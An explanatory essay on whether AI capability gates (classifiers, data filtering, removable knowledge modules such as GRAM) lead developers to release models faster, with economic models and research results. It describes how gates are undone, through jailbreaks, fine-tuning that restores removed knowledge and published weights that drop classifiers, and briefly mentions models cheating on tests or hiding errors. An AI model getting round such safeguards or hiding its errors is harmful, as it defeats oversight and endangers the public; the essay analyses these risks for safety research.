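# Could capability-gating safeguards lead to faster and riskier AI deployment?

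## What risk compensation and capability gates are

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer, as when a driver gets better brakes and then drives faster. A capability gate is a safeguard that withholds a dangerous ability of an AI model, such as advanced virology or hacking, from some or all users while leaving the rest of the model available. Such a gate may cause risk compensation if it leads developers to release a model sooner or to more people, or leads users to watch it less closely. The added risk may offset some or all of the gate's protection.

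Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made such a release in 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives those skills as the main reason for not releasing it to the general public. About 50 organisations got access in April, and by June the company was adding about 150 more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Meanwhile Anthropic built a gate, a set of separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with that gate, to the general public. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it had set the gate to err on the side of caution so as to release the model "both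 safely and quickly".

The gated release was safer than an ungated release to everyone would have been, but in May only vetted organisations had a model of this class. Whether the gate made the world safer depends on the counterfactual release, meaning what the developer would have released, when and to whom, without the gate. If Anthropic would have put the model on sale that summer anyway, the gate reduced the risk. If the company would have kept waiting, the gate increased exposure, meaning how many people use a system, how soon and for what tasks. Everyone then lives with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the gate in place, including dangers the gate does not address. Anthropic had said in April that wider access depended on new safeguards. This suggests that it would have waited, although a stated condition is weak evidence of how long a company would have held out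 against its competitors.

OpenAI did something similar two months later. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed a model called Astra after safety tests revealed critical hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that by September OpenAI was preparing a release that limited the most advanced of those abilities to a handful of partners.

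### Risk compensation and the ideas near it

Risk compensation occurs when a protective measure leads people to take more risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud et al., 2023) describes an experiment in Paris in which experimenters asked pedestrians for directions, either with or without a mask. Pedestrians came 1 to 4 centimetres closer to a masked experimenter. Risk compensation can be partial. Even when the researchers used extreme but credible values in a model of contagion, the shorter distance never cancelled the mask's protection.

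Behavioural adaptation is a wider term, common in road-safety research, for any change in behaviour that follows a safety measure, whether it adds to risk or reduces it. A driver might become more careful, for example, if fastening the seat belt reminds them that they could crash. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans (1991) also objected that the phrase "risk compensation" assumes an explanation before anyone has established one. The same objection applies to AI, because a company that releases a model soon after building a gate may be responding to the gate or to a rival's launch the week before, and nobody can tell which from the dates alone.

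Risk homeostasis is the stronger claim that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a level they accept. Wilde proposed the name in 1982, and *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* likens it to a thermostat. If the adjustment were exact, no safety device could do lasting good unless it also changed the level of risk people accept. One can accept that people compensate and still reject homeostasis. In a virtual-reality version of the mask study, participants moved 12 to 18 per cent closer to a figure in a mask, but they still estimated the chance of infection at their chosen distances to be 36 to 51 per cent lower. Under exact homeostasis, that estimate would have returned to its original level.

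Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else bears the loss. Some writers use the term as another name for risk compensation, as in *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, an article about detecting illness from web searches. But moral hazard can occur without any gain in safety. An insured shopkeeper may stop locking the back door because the insurer would cover a theft, even though the insurance doesn't make burglary less likely. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, reserves the word "disinhibition" for people who have stopped caring about the risk, as a drunk person may, and who are therefore not trading safety for anything.

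Crowding out happens when one party's safety work replaces another's. For example, a bank might buy a gated model and then remove the filter its own engineers had built. The bank may then gain less protection than the gate appeared to add, even if it uses the model only as much as before.

### The offset share

The offset share is the fraction of a measure's expected benefit that changed behaviour cancels:

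offset share = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected if behaviour stayed fixed)

Suppose a model already on the market causes 100 units of harm a year, and a new gate would cut that to 40 if nobody changed their behavior, an expected reduction of 60. Suppose also that the developer responds to the gate by selling the model more widely, and that harm rises in proportion to use.

| Use after the gate | Yearly harm | Actual reduction | Offset share |
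|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 1.5 times as much | 60 | 40 | 1 − 40/60 = 0.33 (partial) |
| 2.5 times as much | 100 | 0 | 1 − 0/60 = 1 (full) |
| 3 times as much | 120 | −20 | 1 + 20/60 = 1.33 (more than full) |

In every row the gate cuts the harm per use by 60 per cent, and only the amount of use differs. A test of the gate alone would therefore give the same result in all four cases. The share can fall below 0 if people respond to the gate by taking extra care.

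Evans wrote the same relation for traffic as actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change, where f is the feedback from users and −f is the offset share. When he sorted the road-safety literature by f, he found studies in every range, from measures that did more good than engineers expected to measures that did harm. The offset share can be calculated for one experiment he describes, his own with Herman from 1976. Drivers in a stationary car had to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Giving their car stronger acceleration added 0.50 seconds to their safety margin, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. The offset share was therefore 0.74 for this one manoeuvre on a closed road.

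The formula gives a meaningless result when the expected reduction is close to zero, which may be true of the Fable release. If Anthropic's behaviour had stayed fixed, only vetted organisations would have continued to use models of this class, and they get a version without the hacking safeguards. The gate would therefore have prevented almost no harm. In that case, it is better to compare total harm with the gate to total harm under the counterfactual release.

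The offset share also leaves out benefits, such as speeding drivers arriving sooner or people getting useful work out of a capable model. A gate with an offset share of 1 has not reduced harm, but it may still have left people better off.

### Kinds of gate

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. A classifier safeguard is a separate AI system that screens requests and answers, and blocks or redirects the dangerous ones. Fable 5's gate is a classifier safeguard, and Anthropic said at launch that it steps in during under 5 per cent of sessions.

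A trusted access programme gives vetted users abilities withheld from the public. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels for hacking-related work: the ordinary model, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a more permissive version for specialists who have a system owner's permission to attack the system as a test. Such a programme is normally added to another gate, because it exempts some users from restrictions that still apply to everyone else.

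Developers can also act earlier, by controlling what the model learns. One way is to filter the training data, for example by removing virology papers before training starts. This produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that also wants to serve virologists has to train a second one. Removable knowledge modules are meant to avoid a second training run. Each module is a part of the model trained to hold one field of knowledge, and the developer can delete it or switch it off without retraining the rest. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that four modules, each on or off, yield 16 versions of the model from a single training run. Anthropic has not used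 the method in any model it sells, and the largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

Roland and colleagues divide these safeguards into two groups. Refusal training and classifiers restrict a model's output but leave the ability inside the model, while filtering and modules aim to keep the ability out or remove it. The difference matters for attackers, and it may also matter for developers, because the more a company trusts its gate, the more freely it may release the gated model.

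### Who responds, and how

A gate could add to risk in two ways, the first of which is by leading to earlier or wider release. The developer has the most influence over this because it sets the date, the price and the list of customers. Regulators contribute when they allow a release they would otherwise have delayed, and business customers contribute when they build the model into products they would otherwise have kept it out of.

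*AI Safety (2024)*, a philosophy paper, illustrates this route with a rock climber. Chalk is a safety aid because it improves the climber's grip, but it also lets the climber get higher, where a fall does far more damage. If the climber will eventually fall, they are better off without the chalk. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption that a fall is inevitable. It doesn't apply to a safeguard that prevents the fall altogether, or that prevents it until someone has put a mat down.

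The other route is looser oversight. A business customer might stop having an employee review the model's work, or a user might stop checking its answers. Developers can monitor their models less, and regulators can inspect less often. Some of this is crowding out, in which the gate replaces checks that others used to make. The replacement can do more harm than good, because a gate covers only a field or two, whereas a human reviewer looks at whatever the model produces. Blocking a model from helping with hacking, for example, does not make it more reliable at bookkeeping.

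What one party does depends on what the others are required to do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this mathematically with a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI, and specialist firms that adapt the system for particular uses. In the model, weak safety rules can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists lead to more safety than having no rules or regulating only one of them. The result is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it is a reason to consider who else develops or adapts a system before assuming that a gate will have its full effect.

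Most research on risk compensation, beginning with Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety, concerns people who take risks with their own bodies. A driver who speeds may kill a pedestrian, but also risks being injured. An AI developer, by contrast, collects the revenue from a release, but if criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage.

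In a hypothetical case, releasing a model would earn a company $10 million and cause $200 million of expected harm. The company would bear a tenth of that harm, or $20 million, through lawsuits and lost customers. This exceeds the gain, so it holds the model back. Then it builds a gate that removes three quarters of the danger. Expected harm from a release falls to $50 million and the company's share to $5 million, so the company releases the model. Expected harm has risen from zero to $50 million even though the gate works as designed. A company that had to bear the whole $50 million would still have held the model back.

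In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds. Gan calls the risk it ignores the hazard externality. The companies finish the final stretch in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint interest. The risk he models is loss of control over AI rather than misuse, and his model contains no gates, so these figures don't show how much faster a gated AI model would be released.

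Gan's calculation also suggests that AI developers differ from ordinary drivers more because they may gain from arriving first than because they shift harm onto others. In his main scenario, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard (the catastrophe rate added up over time) by 0.083. Impatience and the hazard externality together account for less than a tenth of that. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership, but he did not measure the strength of that contest. He set it to whatever value makes companies race at the speed he assumed. The industry does, however, cite competitive pressure when it objects to slowing down.

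## Establish what a gate removes and what it leaves in place

The more of the danger a gate removes, the sooner or more widely a company can safely release the gated model. Removable knowledge modules seem the most promising, because the developer deletes the dangerous knowledge instead of guarding it. Roland and colleagues published one version, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in July 2026.

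### How GRAM works

A language model is a stack of layers, each with thousands of artificial neurons. The model's weights, or parameters, are the strengths of the connections between neurons. During training, the model predicts the next word in a batch of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Normally every batch can change every weight, so knowledge of viruses ends up in the same weights as knowledge of grammar or cooking.

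Before training, GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and assigns each one to a sensitive field. A field's neurons across all the layers form its module. The developer has to label the training text by field, because the label on each batch determines which neurons take part in training on that batch.

During training on virology text, the model makes predictions using its general weights and its virology module, with the other modules off. The virology module learns from every batch of this text. In the experiments, the general weights also learned from about 30 per cent of the sensitive batches in a small model and about half in a larger one. Anthropic's summary simplifies this by describing only the module as learning.

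Training on general text always updates the general weights. For some batches of this text, the software also switches on a module at random, so that the model learns to handle general text with or without the module.

After training, the developer can leave the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. Switching each of the four modules on or off independently gives 16 versions of the model, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. Roland and colleagues mostly tested five versions, one with every module off and four with a single module on. They also tested the model with all four modules on, a combination it had never trained with, and it predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone.

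### How well the removal worked

The researchers scored their models with a compute ratio. For each model size, they trained an ordinary model on all the text, sensitive fields included, and checked about 100 times along the way how well it predicted text from each field. To score a GRAM model without its virology module, they worked out how much training the ordinary model had needed to predict virology text equally well:

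compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to do as well ÷ its full training

A score of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary model. A score of 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. On a removed field, a lower score is better.

The first experiment used 2 million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. With the modules deleted, the model scored 0.77 on the removed topics, compared with 0.78 for models never trained on stories about those topics. In one sample, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. He finds a small glowing alien in his yard when the alien module is on, but sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is deleted.

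A developer can choose how much the general weights learn from sensitive text. When those weights learned from none of it, the story model scored 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general ones. When they learned from all of it, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.97. A company that wanted the best general performance could therefore choose a setting that removes very little and still truthfully say that its model has removable modules.

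The second, more realistic experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and code. The training data also included about 40 million tokens each of virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and programs in Lisp, a rare language that stood in for specialist code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its field about as well as filtering that field out of the training data did, and performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's.

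Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small amount of text. They used 512 passages from each removed field, about half a million tokens, or 1.3 per cent of the ordinary model's training text on the subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, a method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, lost most of its effect. In a smaller version of the attack on the story model, with 128 passages per topic, the model's score on removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86. The researchers describe their attacker as limited and expect that someone with much more text or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

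They also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed fields. The trend is least certain at the two largest sizes, which matter most for commercial models, because each had only one training run.

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering came when half the training text had no labels. With a 400-million-parameter model, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed fields and filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). A filter lets unlabelled virology text through, and the whole model learns from it. GRAM instead switches on every module for unlabelled text. The researchers think that the virology module, which has already specialised, then absorbs most of the virology. But they removed the labels at random, and real labelling errors follow patterns.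 A labelling program that doesn't recognise a new laboratory technique will probably miss it in every paper, leaving the module with no labelled examples of it.

### What a score of 0.6 means

A score of 0.6 means that the model predicts text in the removed field as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training, by which time the ordinary model had read a good deal of virology. The score is not the percentage of the dangerous ability that remains or has been removed. Learning slows as training goes on, so the last 40 per cent of training may add little. If prediction error fell in proportion to training raised to the power −0.1, for example, a model that scored 0.6 would have an error only 5 per cent higher than the finished ordinary model.

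The score could also make the removal look weaker than it is. Most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which a model can predict without knowing any virology. Roland and colleagues looked at individual sentences and found that deleting a module mainly raised the error on specialist words such as "latency" and "fission". A model may therefore score 0.6 and still be useless to someone trying to grow a virus.

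Some virology probably also stayed in the general text because the researchers labelled text by its source. A paper from a biomedical archive counted as virology, but an educational web page about viruses counted as general.

These scores measure only how well a model predicts text, not whether it could help someone carry out a dangerous task. The experiments also left out the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which might strengthen or weaken the separation.

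The result on model size also needs care because each score compares a model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues warn that bigger models are still better at the removed abilities in absolute terms. Suppose a small model correctly answers 30 of 100 virology questions with its module and 20 without it, while a large model answers 80 with its module and 45 without it. Removing the module lowers the large model's score more, but the large model still outscores the small model with its module.

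Something similar happened with a commercial model in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtered model was less dangerous than the unfiltered version but more dangerous than what attackers had before. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot also planned to publish the weights, which would let anyone who downloads the model run it without the company's classifiers.

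### What other gates leave in the weights

Refusal training and classifiers leave the ability inside the model. So an attacker who finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguard, can use that full ability without further training.

Unlearning methods adjust a finished model so that it performs badly in a chosen field. They mostly suppress the knowledge, and fine-tuning can quickly bring it back.

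*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering out whole documents set back the largest model's medical learning by the equivalent of a 30-fold cut in computing power, and filtering out individual tokens set it back by the equivalent of a 7,000-fold cut. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

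On a scale like GRAM's, those setbacks would score about 0.03 and 0.0001, far below 0.6. These scores aren't a fair way to rank the methods, because Rathi and Radford compared their models with smaller, fully trained ones and removed a much larger field. But Rathi and Radford also searched the educational web text for medical passages, which Roland and colleagues did not do for virology. Careful labelling of the text may therefore matter as much as the method used to remove the knowledge afterwards.

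Selective gradient masking is a forerunner of GRAM. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each layer for one sensitive field and let labelled text from that field change only the reserved part, which they then erased. The method gives two versions of a model instead of sixteen. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, removed biology, and counted the fine-tuning steps needed to restore biology to its ordinary level, with each step using 260,000 tokens of biology text. The table compares their results with those for the other gates.

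| Gate | What stays in the weights | What brings the ability back |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training or classifier | All the knowledge | A jailbreak, with no training |
| Unlearning | Much of the knowledge, suppressed | 50 steps in the Wikipedia test |
| Filtered training data | Whatever the filter missed | 325 steps, or 350 with a stricter filter |
| Selective gradient masking | A little that leaks into the general weights | 350 steps |
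| GRAM | Whatever the general weights learned | Partial recovery in the story model, from 0.77 to 0.86 |

The 350 steps used 92 million tokens, about two thirds of all the biology in the original training text. That is a real obstacle for an amateur, but less of one for a well-funded laboratory. Masking also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6 per cent.

One advantage of classifiers over methods that remove knowledge is that they can still block a request when the model gets the knowledge from outside. A model that never learned virology may still be able to work from a virology paper that a user pastes into the conversation or that it finds through a web search. Rathi and Radford therefore argue against relying on data filtering alone. They add that a model without the knowledge has to reason at greater length about a dangerous task, which gives a classifier more to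 detect.

### Later results with larger models

GRAM has to be in place before training starts. In October, Jin, Ma and colleagues adapted the idea to finished models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). They used mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. They added new experts, trained the model so that hazardous knowledge collected in them, and then deleted those experts. Their models were much larger than Roland's. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

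Before any changes, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered 83.2 per cent of the biology questions correctly. Deleting the new experts lowered its score to 62.9 per cent, and a round of unlearning lowered it further, to 32.4 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from unlearning, a kind of removal that fine-tuning easily undoes.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material left out. They put the new experts back for this step and deleted them again afterwards. The model then scored 42.8 per cent, while a version that had only gone through unlearning rose to 78.3 per cent. The method was less robust on another model, Intern-S2, which ended at 55.0 per cent.

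An outsider can't repeat that procedure, because the developer keeps the deleted experts. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 without putting the experts back, as someone who had downloaded it would have to, its score rose to 63.0 per cent, almost exactly where deletion alone had left it. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, which suggests the fine-tuning undid the unlearning but not the deletion. A third model, Gemma 4, kept more of the protection. For a developer that plans to publish its weights, 63.0 is a more realistic figure than 42.8, and even that score came from fine-tuning on harmless text rather than a deliberate attack.

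### What these gates do not cover

Some dangerous abilities depend on knowledge that people also need for ordinary work. Intern-S2 scored 85.8 per cent on ordinary biology and health exam questions after unlearning alone, but 68.2 per cent when the experts were deleted first. The two versions scored within a point of each other on other subjects. A developer has to choose between losing useful biology and leaving some of the danger in place. Roland and colleagues say that for some abilities there may be no clean way to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge.

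A gate also covers only the fields its designers listed. Even with all four modules off, the GRAM model keeps whatever it learned from any chemistry or advice on manipulating people in its general training text. If someone discovers a new danger after training, no module will cover it, so the developer would have to retrain the model or use another kind of gate.

These gates also don't prevent mistakes. Removing knowledge can cause them, because a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. When asked about dry lips, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models suggested cancer as a possible cause. Refusal training can help, and it worked better on their most thoroughly filtered models than on unfiltered ones, but the developer has to add it separately.

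Misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is a different problem. A model might cheat on a test or hide its errors without using any virology. Removing its hacking knowledge could limit the damage it can do, but wouldn't change what it tries to do. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a method related to GRAM to this problem. When the researchers detect unintended behaviour during training, they let only a removable part of the model learn from it. If they miss the behaviour, the model could still learn it in its general weights.

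### How much protection people will infer

In experiments with GRAM on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed about as much as filtering out the same labelled text, and the removal held up about as well against half a million tokens of fine-tuning. These results support a narrower claim than the title of Anthropic's summary, "An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models". The summary describes the limits carefully, but a manager or customer who remembers only the title may believe that the switched-off model has no knowledge of virology.

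The difference matters because people decide how to use a model based on how much protection they think they have. Suppose an ungated model would cause 100 units of harm at its planned scale. Managers think the gate removes 90 per cent of the harm per user, so they triple the number of users and expect 30 units. If the gate removes only half, the harm is 150 units, which is more than the ungated model would have caused at its planned scale. With the correct figure, the managers could have seen this before the release.

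Anyone assessing a gate should therefore ask how much more protection people will infer from it than tests have measured. Nobody can yet measure that difference for GRAM, because no test has shown how much deleting a module reduces a person's chance of completing a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues nevertheless suggest that such methods could help developers deploy capable models more broadly. A company that did so now would be relying on a text-prediction score to decide how widely to release the model.

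## Ask whether the developer is holding back

A gate can lead to wider release only if fear of harm was limiting the release. A company that has kept a model from the public because of the danger can respond to a gate by selling it, but one that already sells its model to nearly everyone who wants it has few customers left to add. Economic models of this choice give offset shares from 0 to well above 1, depending mostly on how far the developer is holding back.

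### One developer without rivals

The simplest model has one developer and one possible disaster. The developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. C is zero at the most the developer could deploy without any risk. S stands for the safety work behind the system, including any gate. The chance of avoiding the disaster is

survival probability = exp(−C/S)

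where exp(−C/S) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −C/S. The probability is 1 when C is zero and falls as C grows relative to S. When C equals S, it is 0.37.

After a disaster the developer has a payoff of zero. If all goes well, its payoff is C + k. Here k is what the developer has if it stays at C = 0, such as the profit from its existing products. It is large for an established company and close to zero for a start-up that will go bankrupt without the release. One unit of C is whatever increase in capability or deployment adds one unit to the payoff. The developer therefore tries to make this as large as possible:

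expected payoff = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the survival probability at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps expanding while the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when they are equal:

1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the developer stays at zero.

Suppose k is 1. With S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 − exp(−1/2), or 39 per cent. Safety work then doubles S to 4. If the developer kept C at 1, the risk would fall to 22 per cent. Instead it chooses C = 3, and the risk rises to 1 − exp(−3/4), or 53 per cent, so the offset share is about 1.8.

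The developer's expected payoff has risen from 1.21 to 1.89, so it has not made a mistake. Doubling S halves the proportional loss from expanding, so the developer expands until C + 1 has doubled from 2 to 4. This triples C from 1 to 3, but the extra safety work covers only a doubling.

Whether the offset is partial or full depends on k. If k is 0, the developer sets C equal to S, survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work is done, and the offset share is exactly 1. If k is negative, meaning the developer would rather have the disaster than go without the release, safety work does reduce the risk, but from a higher starting point. The pattern does not depend on the exponential curve. For example, if the survival probability is 1 − C²/S and k is 0, the developer's choice always makes it two thirds.

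### When the developer reaches a limit

So far C has had no upper limit. In practice a company runs out of customers or computing power, and at some point another user costs more to serve than they bring in. Suppose C cannot go above 3.

| Safety work (S) | C with no limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
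| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

The limit makes no difference up to S = 4. Beyond that, the developer can't respond any further, so more safety work reduces the risk by the full expected amount and the offset share is 0.

Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying common, and later ones made it safer because an airline gains little from flying more recklessly. A racing driver, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster, which may be why some of the strongest evidence of compensation comes from stock-car racing.

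Full offset therefore requires a developer that is doing far less than it would if safety were no concern. Anyone judging a gate can ask what the developer would change if the danger disappeared. There is a lot of room for compensation if it would sell the model to ten times as many people, but little if it already lacks the chips to serve its current customers, at least until it buys more.

The effect also depends on which uses the safeguard protects. In this model, doubling S allows twice the deployment at the same risk, so safety work encourages expansion by making added capability less risky. A safeguard that protects modest uses better than ambitious ones gives the developer less reason to expand. For example, a filter that works on today's AI model but would fail on a stronger one makes today's customers safer without making the stronger model more attractive to release, provided the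 company knows the filter would fail.

A company that has already fixed its release plans for the year can't compensate for a new gate until it makes new plans, so the gate has its full effect until then. A study done during those months would find no compensation, even if the company later released its next model earlier because of the gate.

### When the developer overestimates the safeguard

The developer chooses C based on its estimate of S. Suppose again that k is 1 and that a gate raises S from 2 to 4, but the developer believes it has raised S to 8. The developer then chooses C = 7, and the survival probability is exp(−7/4), or 0.17. With a correct estimate, it would have been 0.47. If the developer had not noticed the improvement, it would have stayed at C = 1, and the survival probability would have been 0.78.

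With a limit of 3, the same error does no harm because the developer would have chosen C = 3 anyway. Overestimating a gate is therefore most dangerous when a company has been holding a model back. Such a company is also the most likely to study the gate's test results before deciding.

General overconfidence has a different effect. A developer that always believes S is twice its real value chooses C = 3 when S is 2 and C = 7 when S is 4, and survival falls from 0.22 to 0.17. Every release is much more dangerous than it would be with a realistic developer, but the added safeguard makes less difference than before. The error to look for with a new gate is therefore one about that gate in particular.

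### How much restraint there is

One objection to applying this model to AI is that developers show little restraint. If they are already moving almost as fast as they can, a safeguard can't speed them up much, so safety work reduces risk as usual. A defender of the model can accept this for weak systems and still expect restraint to grow. When a system could bring enormous gains but also carries a large risk, a developer has more reason to move well below its top speed. It then becomes a bigger concern that the developer will respond to safeguards by speeding up. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public is one sign that restraint has begun to grow.

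Statements by company leaders point in a different direction. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two of them at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both wanted restraint, yet neither company was pausing, which suggests that competition, more than fear of harm, was setting the pace of development.

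The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a company can hold back one model while selling another as widely as possible. It can also develop at full speed but be careful about release. Restraint therefore has to be judged for the particular model and ability behind the gate, rather than from an impression of the whole industry.

If ten companies are holding back and one thinks the risk is much smaller than the others do, that company will probably deploy first. Tests of dangerous abilities and honest measurements of how well a gate works give all ten an accurate picture of the danger, which can reduce risk even where compensation is strong.

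### The dangerous valley

In the single-developer model, the developer may accept a level of risk that suits it but not everyone else. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes what happens when the developer bears only part of the harm. The paper is about alignment, which it defines as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended, including refusing to help with misuse.

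If a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer withholds it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If the system is very safe, the developer releases it and society is mostly safe. Guest and colleagues call the range in between the dangerous valley, where the system is safe enough for its release to benefit the developer but not society.

The company in the earlier example would earn $10 million from a release and bear a tenth of the $200 million of expected harm. It releases the model once expected harm falls below $100 million, so a gate that removes just over half the harm is enough for a release. If customers gain another $30 million from using the model, society benefits only when expected harm is below $40 million, which requires a gate that removes more than 80 per cent of it. A gate that removes between 50 and 80 per cent therefore puts the model in the valley.

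The worst gate in this example removes 51 per cent, because it leads to a release that causes $98 million of harm. Every improvement after that reduces the harm. Adding protection is therefore dangerous only if it prompts the developer to release the model and the protection then stops improving. The range of protection levels at which the developer releases a model that does more harm than good depends on how much of the harm the developer bears. If it bore a quarter, it would release exactly when society begins to benefit. If it bore more, it would hold back some models that would do more good than harm.

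Guest and colleagues apply the idea to anyone who influences a release, including regulators. They also apply it to the decision to start or continue training a model, since a capable enough model might be dangerous before release.

A developer can enter the valley even with an accurate view of the risk. Guest and colleagues treat a false sense of security as a separate problem. A safeguard may seem to work when it doesn't, or it may work on present systems and lead people to expect it to work on later ones. Their example closest to a capability gate, given in a footnote, is a model trained not to advise on using viruses as weapons. The people deciding on its release might not realise that it still advises on other pathogens.

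Guest and colleagues even suggest that a visible failure can be useful. Microsoft could probably have used existing techniques to make its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, less blatantly misaligned. Its bad behaviour caused little harm and made more people aware of the problem, whereas a well-behaved Bing might have reassured them about future systems that the same techniques could not control. This is speculation about one chatbot, and they do not conclude from it that safety work is a bad idea. They expect that institutions can manage these problems well enough for supporting alignment to be highly beneficial.

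### Whether delaying a failure makes it worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further in *AI Safety*, the paper with the climber and the chalk. They argue that safety measures can do harm by postponing a failure until AI is more powerful. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. For AI, they suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
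3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

This argument does not require anyone to compensate, though compensation would strengthen the third premise. Even if developers carried on as if the safety measure did not exist, AI would grow more powerful during the extra years before the failure.

The argument does not apply to many ordinary precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel or locking a door, because they do not lead to more dangerous scalpels or more capable burglars.

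A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure this year would do 100 units of damage, and this figure grows by 10 per cent a year. The chance of failure is 20 per cent a year without a safety measure and 5 per cent with it. The table gives the expected damage from the first failure for dangerous periods of different lengths.

| Length of the dangerous period | Without the measure | With the measure |
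|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 120 | 61 |
| 20 years | 154 | 157 |
| No end | 167 | No upper limit |

Over ten years the second and third premises are both true. If a failure happens, its average damage is 153 with the measure and 135 without it. But the measure lowers the chance of any failure from 89 to 40 per cent, which halves the expected damage. Over 20 years the expected damage is about the same under both policies. If the danger never ends, some failure is certain under either policy, and the argument succeeds.

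Cappelen and his co-authors give reasons for doubting that safety will ever be good enough. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and equipment. Each step towards near-perfect safety is also harder than the last, as hitting the centre of a dartboard is much harder than hitting the board, while causing damage takes no precision. They expect AI to help with safety as well as harm, but think that even a short period in which it helps more with harm could be disastrous.

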